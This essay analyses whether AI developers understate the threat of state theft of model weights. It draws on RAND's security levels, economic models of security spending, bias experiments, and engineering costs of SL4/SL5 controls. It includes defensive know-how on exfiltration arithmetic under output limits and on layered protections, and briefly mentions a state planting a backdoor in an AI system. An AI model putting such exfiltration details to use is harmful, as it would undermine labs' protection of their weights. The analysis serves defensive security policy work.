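# Do security costs lead AI developers to play down state attackers?

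## Security levels, state attackers and what it means to dispute a threat model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out of a company's network hard but not impossible. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on the board of OpenAI.

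Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, have to decide which thieves to defend against. Foreign intelligence services are the hardest to stop. Protection against them costs money, delays products and slows research, so a developer would save money and time if lawmakers, customers and its own managers believed it didn't need to plan for such attackers. But "playing down" the threat can refer to several different claims, and a developer could make some of them while still expecting a theft soon. Objecting to this kind of protection therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer is playing down the threat to save money.

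### What a thief gets

Training is the expensive part of making a model, and it produces the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for training, doing months of research or assembling a specialist team.

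According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. Once the model runs on the thief's own machines, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use.

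A stolen weight file works at once, while other thefts from AI companies take longer to benefit the thief. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Toner told senators that this speeds the rival up but cannot copy a model wholesale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen research ideas may be worth more in the long run than any single model. However, only a thief with chips, data and good engineers can use them.

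None of this applies to an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal. A developer that plans to publish has an unusual stake in the matter, because a legal duty to keep weights away from foreign states would forbid the release.

### Attackers and the levels that should stop them

A threat model is a defender's statement of which attackers, with what resources and aims, a system must withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example. Its adversary is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber powers, with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and skills well ahead of anything public. The assets to protect are the weights of the lab's most capable models, its research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs.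 The attacker may try to copy these, corrupt them or make them unusable, and may come through employees, suppliers, the building or the network. If the adversary were a criminal gang instead, most of what the lab has to build would change.

Labs write their own threat models and keep much of the detail private, often for good reason. RAND did not object to this where a company has only its own money at stake. It worried about models whose theft would hurt other people, because then one security team's odd view of the world has consequences far outside the company. RAND therefore proposed a common scale that sorts hacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5.

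| Attacker category | Rough team and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
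| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| **OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (state attackers begin here)** | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state backing | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
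| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, years, with access built up over decades | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly stop most of these |

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, repeats the same budgets and team sizes, so the figures also appear outside RAND's own work.

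State attackers first appear at OC4, which differs from OC3 more in government backing than in money. A rich criminal group might match the tenfold larger budget, but it would lack the legal cover and the power to intercept traffic on communications networks that a government provides. OC5 differs from OC4 mostly in scale, with a budget a hundred times larger.

The two state categories also differ in how often they occur. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The categories describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service might spend $10 million on one company and $1 billion on another. A small AI firm can reasonably doubt that it would be the target of an OC5 operation. It has weaker grounds for ruling out an OC4 operation, although those are also spread across every other kind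 of target a state cares about.

The older security term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) means a skilled, patient and usually state-backed intruder. SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, uses this term, which overlaps with OC4 and OC5 but matches neither.

RAND's wording gets more cautious towards the top of the scale. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while its wording for SL5 is "could plausibly be claimed to". In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The scale estimates roughly how much security a developer would probably need to stop a given attacker, but RAND did not prescribe a level for any lab. A developer can therefore accept all of these estimates and still object to building SL4.

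### Five objections

A small inequality helps to keep the possible objections apart. Let *p* be the chance that a state steals the weights under the lab's present defences, and *q* the chance once the lab has built stronger ones. Let *L* be the loss that the theft would cause, and *C* the compliance cost, meaning the money, delay and lost research productivity that come with the stronger defences. They are worth building when

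(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Threat denial is the claim that *p* is small, either because states are unlikely to try or because they are unlikely to succeed. Some experts RAND interviewed held the second view, believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. The claim counts as threat denial only if it concerns the weights. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the frontier labs' industry body that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use AI agents in their attacks. Meserole thus acknowledged that state hackers are active, but left open whether they will target the labs' own models.

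The infeasibility objection is that no private company can stop a determined state, so *q* is about as large as *p* and the spending achieves nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument in a 2024 letter defending open-weight models, excerpted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*. He wrote that America's adversaries "are great at espionage" and that stealing a model is "relatively easy".

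Someone who makes the disproportion objection may accept that the attack is likely and that the defence would work, but still think *C* is too high. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the worry that overly strict security rules could hold back innovation and keep small firms out of the market, but does not adopt it as a conclusion.

The government-responsibility objection is that defending against foreign states is the government's job, not a company's. Both sides may agree that the inequality holds and disagree only about who should bear *C*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo takes a related but milder view and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo is the first-named author of the 2024 RAND study, so there is little reason to suspect him of playing down state attackers.

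The last objection, irrelevance, is that *L* is small because similar models are public or rivals are close behind. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if open-weight models trail the best ones by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights add little. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because stealing it could let a lagging country leap ahead.

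Threat denial is the only one of the five that has to be a claim about whether the theft will happen. Zuckerberg's argument depends on *p* being high. If states were poor at espionage, keeping models closed would work, and his case for publishing them would lose one of its reasons.

These objections can overlap in practice. A state that would gain little from a theft has less reason to attempt one, so a speaker who starts by arguing irrelevance can end up denying the threat without noticing. Infeasibility is also a matter of degree. Even if nothing can stop an OC5 operation, SL4 would force a state to use one of its few top-priority efforts where a routine one used to be enough, which lowers the chance of theft without eliminating it. The infeasibility objection is much stronger against a demand for SL5 than against a demand for SL4. A developer that claims at different times that states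 could not get in and that nobody could keep them out needs to explain which it believes.

### Motive, conduct and truth

A developer has a motive to play down state attackers if it saves money when others take them less seriously. It acts on that motive if the saving changes what it says or does. It is wrong if what it says is false. A developer can have the motive without acting on it, and it can be right even when it speaks purely out of self-interest.

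Zuckerberg's letter is a good example of the last. At the time, Meta published the weights of its leading models, so an argument that secrecy is futile suited it. But RAND agreed with him on the central point. It thought standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and Meta's interest doesn't make that false. A reader who knew nothing about Meta's finances could still see that the letter is weaker in moving from "a state can steal it" to "publish it". Publication gives the weights to everyone, whereas theft gives them to one intelligence service, which Banerjee thinks would be unlikely to release them because of the diplomatic consequences of being found out.

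A speaker's motive matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Anyone can check the premise of "Rivals will publish an equivalent model within three months", but "Our security team considers state theft unlikely" is only as reliable as the people saying it. Many claims about state attackers are of the second kind because the evidence is secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND concluded that counting detected operations would understate the threat. The public record is thin, and none of the three thefts of AI secrets that Toner listed involved frontier weights: an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them on AI chips, and there was a breach at Mercor, a supplier of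 training data. An honest analyst could find that list reassuring or see it as a sign of a larger problem. When the evidence allows both readings, self-serving bias can shift even a sincere judgement towards the one that benefits the person making it.

AI security companies have the opposite interest, because they do better when labs fear capable attackers. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, co-wrote the RAND study, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. That may be a reason to check RAND's reasoning carefully, but it doesn't refute it, just as Meta's interest didn't refute Meta's position.

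A motive can also influence what people do without leading them to claim anything. In April 2025, Dean thought that American labs had little incentive to tighten security that year, because open models were close behind and he expected the labs to gain more from giving many employees access to the weights than from restricting it. A lab in that position could warn often about foreign spies and still protect its weights poorly.

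### How to tell whether cost drives a claim

If cost drives what developers say about state attackers, those who would find security most expensive should be the most doubtful about the threat. The comparison is only fair if they are all discussing the same target. A start-up that thinks no state wants its weights may be right about its own weights, so the useful evidence is what start-ups and large labs each say about theft from the leading labs. Honest judgement might even produce the opposite pattern, since a lab that finds security cheap will probably have more of it and therefore less to fear.

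A change over time is better evidence because the speaker stays the same. If a government offered to pay for security, or a legislature exempted a class of firms from security requirements, and the firms that benefited soon began to describe state theft as a serious danger with no new intelligence to explain it, that would suggest costs had influenced what they said before. But costs and threats often change at the same time. Dean expected American labs to tighten security in 2026 because their models would by then speed up AI research. That makes the weights more attractive to a thief and gives a lab an honest reason to change its mind.

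A company is clearly playing down state attackers if it tells legislators that state theft is a remote worry while its internal plans treat it as the expected case. Smaller gaps between public and private positions are harder to interpret, because the people who write to legislators are rarely the ones who run security, and security staff have their own interest in a larger budget. Unattributed interviews and anonymous polls get closer to private opinion, but they seldom show whether the same person says something different in public.

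All three tests work best on threat denial. The disproportion objection should change with cost because it is partly a claim about cost, so a developer that drops it when someone else offers to pay is being consistent. But the chance that a foreign intelligence service will try to steal a file does not depend on what its owner would have to spend to guard it. If a developer's estimate of that chance rises and falls with its own security costs, the changes are due to something other than evidence about spies.

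## What economic models and bias experiments predict

How much a developer gains by playing down state attackers depends on how much it would have to spend if everyone took them seriously. The inequality (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C* shows only whether a particular package of defences is worth buying. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the model that economists usually start from when they ask how much to spend in total. With a few assumed numbers, the model also shows how much a regulator's mistake is worth to a company.

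### The Gordon-Loeb model

A company has information to protect. Let *v* be the chance that an attack on it succeeds under present defences, and *z* the extra money the company spends on security. *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that the attack still succeeds after that spending. *L* is the loss from a theft multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. The net benefit of the spending is then

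[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is what it costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

−(∂*S*/∂*z*) × *L* = 1

A company can play down the threat by claiming that states are unlikely to attack, which lowers *L*, or that their attacks are likely to fail, which lowers *v*. Under this equation, either claim usually reduces the amount the company should spend on security.

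Gordon and Loeb tried two families of breach function, *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b* and *v*^(*az* + 1), where *a* and *b* measure how effective the spending is. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of *vL*, the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing more on security. Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved the same limit for a much wider class of functions. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50%, and he got arbitrarily close to 100% by relaxing one technical condition. In his examples a finite budget removes nearly all the risk, so spending most of that budget is worthwhile.

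A lab could not use the 37% rule as a ceiling on spending to defend against states. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses, where a decision-maker would reasonably pay extra to avoid the worst case. The rule also caps spending at a share of the expected loss, and a lab and a government can disagree widely about whose losses to count.

### What a regulator's belief is worth

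The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate any real lab's costs. Suppose that *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), with *v* = 0.2 and *a* = 1 per $10 million. The first $10 million then halves the chance of theft, and $20 million cuts it to a third. Suppose too that a state is certain to try, so that *L* is simply the loss from a theft. Solving the equation above gives

*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1) / *a*

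If the lab itself would lose $1 billion, *vaL* is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the lab should spend 3.47 times $10 million, or about $35 million. But a stolen model can also hurt people who have no stake in the lab. If the total loss to society is $10 billion, the best amount to spend rises to about $131 million.

| Who decides, and on what belief | *v* | Loss counted | Best spending | Chance of theft afterwards |
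|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, counting its own loss | 0.2 | $1 billion | $35 million | 4.5% |
| Regulator, counting everyone's loss | 0.2 | $10 billion | $131 million | 1.4% |
| Regulator who wrongly believes *v* is 0.05 | 0.05 | $10 billion | $61 million | 0.7% expected, 2.8% in fact |

A rule that required $131 million of security spending would have a net cost to the lab of about $66 million, because the lab would have spent $35 million anyway and the additional security also protects its own property. If the lab persuades the regulator that *v* is 0.05, the requirement falls to $61 million and the net cost to about $10 million. The regulator's false belief saves the lab nearly $57 million and raises society's expected loss from theft by about $141 million.

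Once the regulator thinks *v* is 0.02, further persuasion saves the lab nothing, because the rule requires only the $35 million that the lab would choose anyway. A developer with this motive wants the threat to look small, but gains nothing by convincing anyone that it is zero.

A lab could lower the requirement without denying the threat. The formula multiplies *v* by *L*, so convincing the regulator that a theft would do a quarter of the damage also brings the requirement down to $61 million. A lab that cared only about cost would use whichever argument its audience found easier to believe. The irrelevance objection may often be the safer choice, because anyone can examine published models but not intelligence about foreign spies.

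The infeasibility objection works differently because it can increase the required spending. A regulator who decides that security spending is ten times less effective than it had thought should ask for more of it, about $347 million in this example, because reducing the risk now takes more money. The requirement drops below the original $131 million only if the regulator thinks the spending is more than 170 times less effective. Anyone who uses the objection to save money therefore has a reason to claim that defence against states is hopeless rather than just difficult.

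### When a little security buys nothing

The smooth curve is probably the least realistic part of this example. A lab that screens its employees thoroughly but leaves its network open to an intelligence service gets less than half the protection of a lab that does both. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs change their result and that a large enough fixed cost makes it best to spend nothing.

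Suppose that spending less than $250 million gives no protection against a state, and that spending $250 million gives complete protection. The lab expects to lose 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, so it should ignore states and spend its security budget on criminals. Society expects to lose $2 billion and would want the lab to pay the $250 million. In the smooth version, the lab would choose to spend $35 million and society would want $131 million, but here the lab would spend nothing on states and society would want $250 million. The lab therefore has a much stronger reason to argue about the threat model, since leaving states out of it removes the entire cost.

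In the second of Gordon and Loeb's two families, information that is almost certain to leak is extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular value of *a*, the best spending was zero when the vulnerability *v* was below about 10% or above about 70%. A manager can therefore sincerely decide to spend nothing on security, whether because they think spies will never get in or because they think spies always will.

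In these models the attacker doesn't react to the defence, but in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) the attacker sees how good the defences are and then chooses how many times to try. If each attempt costs *c* and success is worth *G*, a rational attacker gives up once the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*). The cost of pushing it that low is the paper's "Price of Deterrence". The defender's best choice can jump between paying this price in full, spending less and spending nothing.

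Their formula implies that an AI lab with little to lose from a theft should spend nothing to prevent it. If each attempt costs the state $10 million, the upper budget for RAND's OC4 operations, and the weights are worth $1 billion to it, the state gives up once each attempt has about a 1% chance of working. With the same breach function as before, lowering that chance from 20% to 1% costs the lab about $191 million. If the lab spends nothing, the state keeps trying until its overall chance of success is about 96%. A lab that would lose $1 billion should therefore pay the $191 million, but a start-up that would lose $100 million should pay nothing, because its expected loss of $96 million is smaller than the cost of prevention. Paying becomes worthwhile at a private loss of roughly $200 million.

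If the weights are worth $100 billion to the state, however, the cost of deterring it rises to about $20 billion, and the large lab should give up on deterrence too. A lab can therefore have less private reason to protect a model the more a state wants it, even though the public has more reason to want it protected. This assumes that an intelligence service weighs costs as a company would, which is doubtful. But a state that cared less about money would be even harder to deter, which would give a lab more reason not to try.

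### Harm to others, rivals who do not follow, and reasons for alarm

Economists call the difference between a $1 billion loss and a $10 billion one an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. It is the first of two market failures that Nevo describes in the essay on SL5 published by IFP, an American think tank. His example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes a similar argument about companies in general, and calls the resulting underinvestment in security "rational".

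Nevo's other market failure is the race between labs. A lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. In the worked example, the $35 million programme prevents about $155 million of the lab's own expected loss. If the programme also slowed research enough to lose the lab $150 million of business to a competitor, its total cost would be $185 million, and the lab would do better without it.

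These two failures lead to different lobbying. A lab that neglects security because the harm falls on others will oppose a rule that makes it pay. A lab held back only by competition should welcome a rule that binds all its competitors, because the $150 million loss disappears when everyone slows down together. Foreign rivals complicate this, since an American rule would not bind them. Still, a lab that blames competition for its weak security and then opposes a common standard should explain why.

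AI developers also have reasons to make the threat sound bigger. Nevo accepts that they have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and staff who worry about spies are more likely to put up with inconvenient security. Government business is another reason. Nevo writes that the value of AI-related federal contracts grew by almost 1,200% between August 2022 and August 2023, to $4.6 billion, and a defence ministry is unlikely to trust a supplier that dismisses the threat from foreign intelligence services. He also wants the government to fund highly secure data centres, at a cost in the tens of billions of dollars, and a lab that hopes to use them benefits if officials are alarmed.

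Regulation can give a large company an advantage. A lab with billions in revenue could easily absorb a fixed cost of $250 million that would put a smaller competitor out of business. The large lab might therefore exaggerate the threat from state attackers to get a rule that imposes such a cost. This only works if the large lab can meet the rule without much trouble, so it should prefer standards close to what it already does or plans to do.

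### What each kind of developer should be expected to argue

A start-up has less to lose from theft and a smaller business to spread the fixed costs over. It should oppose any requirement to stop state attackers, mostly by arguing that the cost is disproportionate and that it isn't a likely target. It gains little from denying that states want the leading labs' weights. An exemption for small developers would meet its needs, so it should lose interest in the subject once it gets one. The exceptions are start-ups that expect to outgrow the exemption and those that build their products on someone else's open-weight model. The second group would share the interests of the model's publisher.

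A duty to keep weights from foreign states would prevent an open-weight developer from releasing its model, and the company would lose whatever it hoped to gain from publishing. Open-weight developers therefore have the strongest motive of the three groups to oppose such a duty, but they gain little by denying the threat. They do better by arguing that states will get in anyway, or that a theft would change little. They may even play up foreign espionage. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter fits this prediction well, but it is only modest support because it was already public when the prediction was made.

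Frontier labs have incentives both to emphasize the threat from state attackers and to play it down. They have the most to lose from a theft, they want government customers, and some rules would hurt their smaller competitors more than them. But under a demanding standard, they would also spend the most money and lose the most research time. They will probably warn loudly about foreign spies and support moderate standards, but either resist a binding duty to stop OC5 operations or ask the government to pay for it. They would be unlikely to deny the threat outright, because customers would doubt that a company unconcerned about espionage could protect their secrets.

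A frontier lab can still protect its weights too little without saying anything misleading. In the worked example, the lab views the threat accurately but spends $35 million on protection when society would want it to spend $131 million. So if cost affects frontier labs, it should affect what they build more than what they say about state attackers. If frontier labs deny the threat more readily than start-ups do, this account of their incentives is missing something important.

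### Sincere error

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows the true odds and decides what to say about them. But people who would benefit from a conclusion often come to believe it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly assigned half to be plaintiffs suing for $100,000 and half to be defendants. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and accurate guesses earned a reward. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs who received no further help, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. Thirty-five per cent of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal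 fees every five minutes.

The researchers asked the other pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case first. The gap between the guesses shrank to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. The same researchers had earlier tried just telling people about the bias, which had no effect. Students who heard about it expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this line of work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an earlier version of the experiment and got results largely in line with the original.

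The bias develops quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with roles assigned by lot or by similar methods. Afterwards they predicted the outcome in an anonymous survey, so they had nobody left to persuade. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. In most of the classes, the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Spamann reminded some of them that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer", but this had no detectable effect.

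An example from criminal law is closer to a company's judgement about an attacker, because it involves professionals judging risk in their own field. Psychological experts who assess how dangerous a defendant is gave higher risk scores on the same facts when they believed the prosecution had hired them, according to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits.

Self-interest also affects judgements of fairness. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and asked what another deserved for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 when participants imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined that someone else had. The government-responsibility objection is also a claim about who should fairly pay, so it may be at least as open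 to this bias as an estimate of what foreign spies will do.

### From courtrooms to espionage

People in these experiments judged an uncertain question from mixed evidence while on one side of it. Developers judging state attackers are in much the same position, and experience is unlikely to protect them. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators of teachers' contracts may have the bias too, and they argue that a litigant would need many disappointing verdicts to notice it. Labs get even less feedback than litigants, who eventually learn the court's decision, because a state that has copied a model's weights has good reason to keep it secret.

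It is harder to infer the size of the effect on developers from these experiments. In the earlier bargaining experiments, plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants', but that doesn't mean either side was wrong by a factor of two. If a developer's sincere estimate of *v* were off by that much, at 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the regulator accepted it, required spending in the worked example would fall from $131 million to $90 million. The developer would save $41 million without any dishonesty, though this is less than it would save with the fourfold error, which reduced required spending to $61 million.

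Spamann also points out that if people who differ only in their assigned role make different predictions, at least one group must be biased, but the difference alone doesn't show which. Likewise, a disagreement between a lab and an AI security company doesn't show which of them is biased. Outside experiments, people also choose their employers. Someone who thinks foreign spies are the main danger may go into security work, and someone who doesn't may start a company that publishes its weights. Their opinions would then differ even if neither job had changed anyone's mind.

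People in a lab also have different roles. If a role is enough to bias judgement, the head of security should overestimate the threat while the head of research underestimates it, and the company's position will depend on whose view prevails. Gordon and Loeb explicitly left this conflict out of their model. The students who bargained had no colleagues with an opposing job, so their results probably apply more to an individual founder than to a large lab with a strong security team.

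The cause of the bias is also disputed, which affects how to test for it. Spamann avoids the term "self-serving bias" because the distortion persists after people give up their role and no longer have a motive. He thinks it fits better with a tendency to make the evidence form a coherent story. If he is right, a developer who sincerely came to doubt the threat while security was expensive might go on doubting it after someone else offered to pay. A quick change of position would then suggest that the argument was calculated, but a lack of change would not rule out bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) notes earlier evidence that coherence effects disappear after some time, so a slow change of mind over the following months would be compatible with a sincere mistake.

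A lab could easily copy the remedy that worked in the bargaining experiment. Before its leaders decide that states are not a serious threat, they could write down the strongest argument that a state would try to steal the weights and succeed. The students had all the relevant evidence in their 27 pages and only needed to consider the half they had been ignoring. A lab's leaders would lack some of the relevant evidence, because governments keep much of what they know about foreign intelligence operations secret.

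## Engineering estimates of what defence against states costs

The $250 million fixed cost in the earlier worked example was an assumption, and real prices are hard to find. RAND listed the measures that make up SL4 and SL5 without pricing them, and the SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 has no cost figures either. But both give engineering details, such as how many people may copy the weights and how much data may leave the building. These are enough to tell which measures mostly cost money, which cause delay and which make researchers less productive.

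### What the two top levels add

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 also bears the costs of SL4.

| Measure | SL4 | SL5 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | Weights on separate machines with a few managed connections | Weights on a fully disconnected network or inside purpose-built sealed devices | Productivity; money for buildings |
| Output limits | Hardware caps yearly output at, for example, 5% of the weights' size | No more than 50 gigabytes a month leaves the isolated network | Small for research, possibly huge for a public service |
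| Confidential computing | Chips decrypt the weights only in a protected area | Sealed devices hold the weights and cannot output them | Delay, until suitable chips exist |
| Fewer people with access | At most 20 people can copy the weights (a rule carried over from SL3) | Nobody works with the system alone | Productivity |
| Staff vetting | Checks like those on people who handle US nuclear weapons | Guards and counterintelligence support for key staff | Delay in hiring; lost candidates |
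| Supplier vetting | Audited hardware and a short list of approved software | Software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Money and delay |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight | Money; some productivity |

Isolation hinders researchers who need to look inside a model. RAND pointed out that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, gives users full access to the weights and so already breaks the SL3 rules. Thiergart and colleagues go further and ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. A researcher there can't try a line of code, see what happens and try another, because every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature first. SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours for review of any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so five successive one-line fixes would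 take at least five days. This delay is a serious problem if research depends on changing that code, but only a minor nuisance if the code rarely changes.

A lab can recover some of this productivity by spending money on internal tools. RAND's SL3 rules let about 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, and 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network. But many researchers only want to adjust a model's behaviour, and a lab could build them a narrow interface that does this without revealing the weights. Better tools of this kind would make the limits on full access less of a hindrance.

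Confidential computing is different because a lab can't get it sooner by spending more. Chip makers have to design such features into their chips years before the chips go on sale. The technique keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks.

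Background checks cost little compared with losing the people who fail them or won't wait for them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that US government clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that labs depended on many foreign staff whom they couldn't replace. The 2026 standard therefore uses five tiers of private vetting instead, and labs would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. The standard concedes that private vetting has inherent limits and may not be enough without government help.

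Vetting suppliers could be a large engineering project. RAND thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it relies on so many other packages, and that securing or replacing it would take a very significant effort. It also said that gaps in hardware auditing were particularly large for AI chips and network cards.

The layers are expensive because they have to be independent. RAND counts a layer only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. If a state has a 30% chance of defeating any one layer, four independent layers would all fail about 0.8% of the time, and eight about 0.007%. Most of that benefit disappears if a single flaw opens half of them. A lab therefore needs skilled people to build and attack each layer separately, and can't just buy the same product eight times. The security team RAND describes for SL4 has about 100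 people, at least ten with first-hand experience of state-level hacking.

### The arithmetic of an output limit

An output limit slows theft of the weights because they are so large. If they occupy *W* bytes and at most *R* bytes can leave each second, an intruder with complete control of the machines needs at least *W*/*R* seconds to get a full copy out. For a model of 2 terabytes and a limit of 1 megabyte per second, that is 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A lab can enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry more, so it works even if the intruder has compromised all the software and nobody has noticed.

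But if the same machines also serve the public and produce a million tokens per second, at 4 bytes per token, their ordinary answers come to 4 megabytes per second. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let an attacker copy out the whole model in under six days.

RAND's proposed limits are much tighter than either figure. The last column below assumes the thief takes a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which RAND said would still perform decently.

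| Limit or traffic | Bytes per second | Tokens per second | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, no tighter limit | 4 million | 1 million | 5.8 days | 1.4 days |
| Limit of 1 megabyte per second | 1 million | 250,000 | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| RAND's SL5 figure, 50 gigabytes a month | about 19,000 | about 4,750 | 40 months | 10 months |
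| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights a year | about 3,200 | about 790 | 20 years | 5 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 allowance is looser than the SL4 one. The difference is understandable because at SL5 several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expected public services to run on separate sealed devices.

How disruptive the output limit is depends largely on which system an engineer has in mind. RAND suggested giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, which is a lot of text and charts. Even if fifty researchers all conspired to steal the 2-terabyte model, they would need more than three years. A lab could probably impose this limit on a research cluster with little trouble. For the public service, the SL4 example means cutting output by more than 99.9%. Engineers working on the two systems could therefore disagree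 about the limit and both be right about their own system, and their disagreement need not have anything to do with foreign spies.

They could also disagree about where to apply the limit. RAND allows a lab to keep copies of the weights at several protected sites. If each site had its own 5% allowance, a lab could spread a million tokens per second over about 1,260 sites. But an intruder who got into all of them by the same route could take a different slice of the weights from each and have the whole model in the same six days, so the total across all sites matters more than the limit at any one.

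Another uncertainty is how much of the model a thief needs. RAND advised labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the stored file. On that assumption, the SL4 allowance falls from about 790 tokens per second to about 79. Larger models would loosen the limit, and more customers would tighten it.

To reduce the traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs remove a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, or send out only summaries. They acknowledge that limiting outgoing data assumes weights much larger than the necessary output, and that a lab where this isn't true needs other controls. Training across several data centres is a particular problem because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. Under their rules, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. They speculate that the sites could synchronise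 once a day by moving disks, but accept that such training may prove infeasible. A lab that already trains across several sites would have to change how it trains to follow these rules, which could cost far more than the cables.

### Is SL5 possible yet?

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5, because the sealed devices that would let a lab serve customers without exposing the weights did not exist, and because carrying out all the measures would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer who called SL5 infeasible at that time was agreeing with RAND, which had created the standard.

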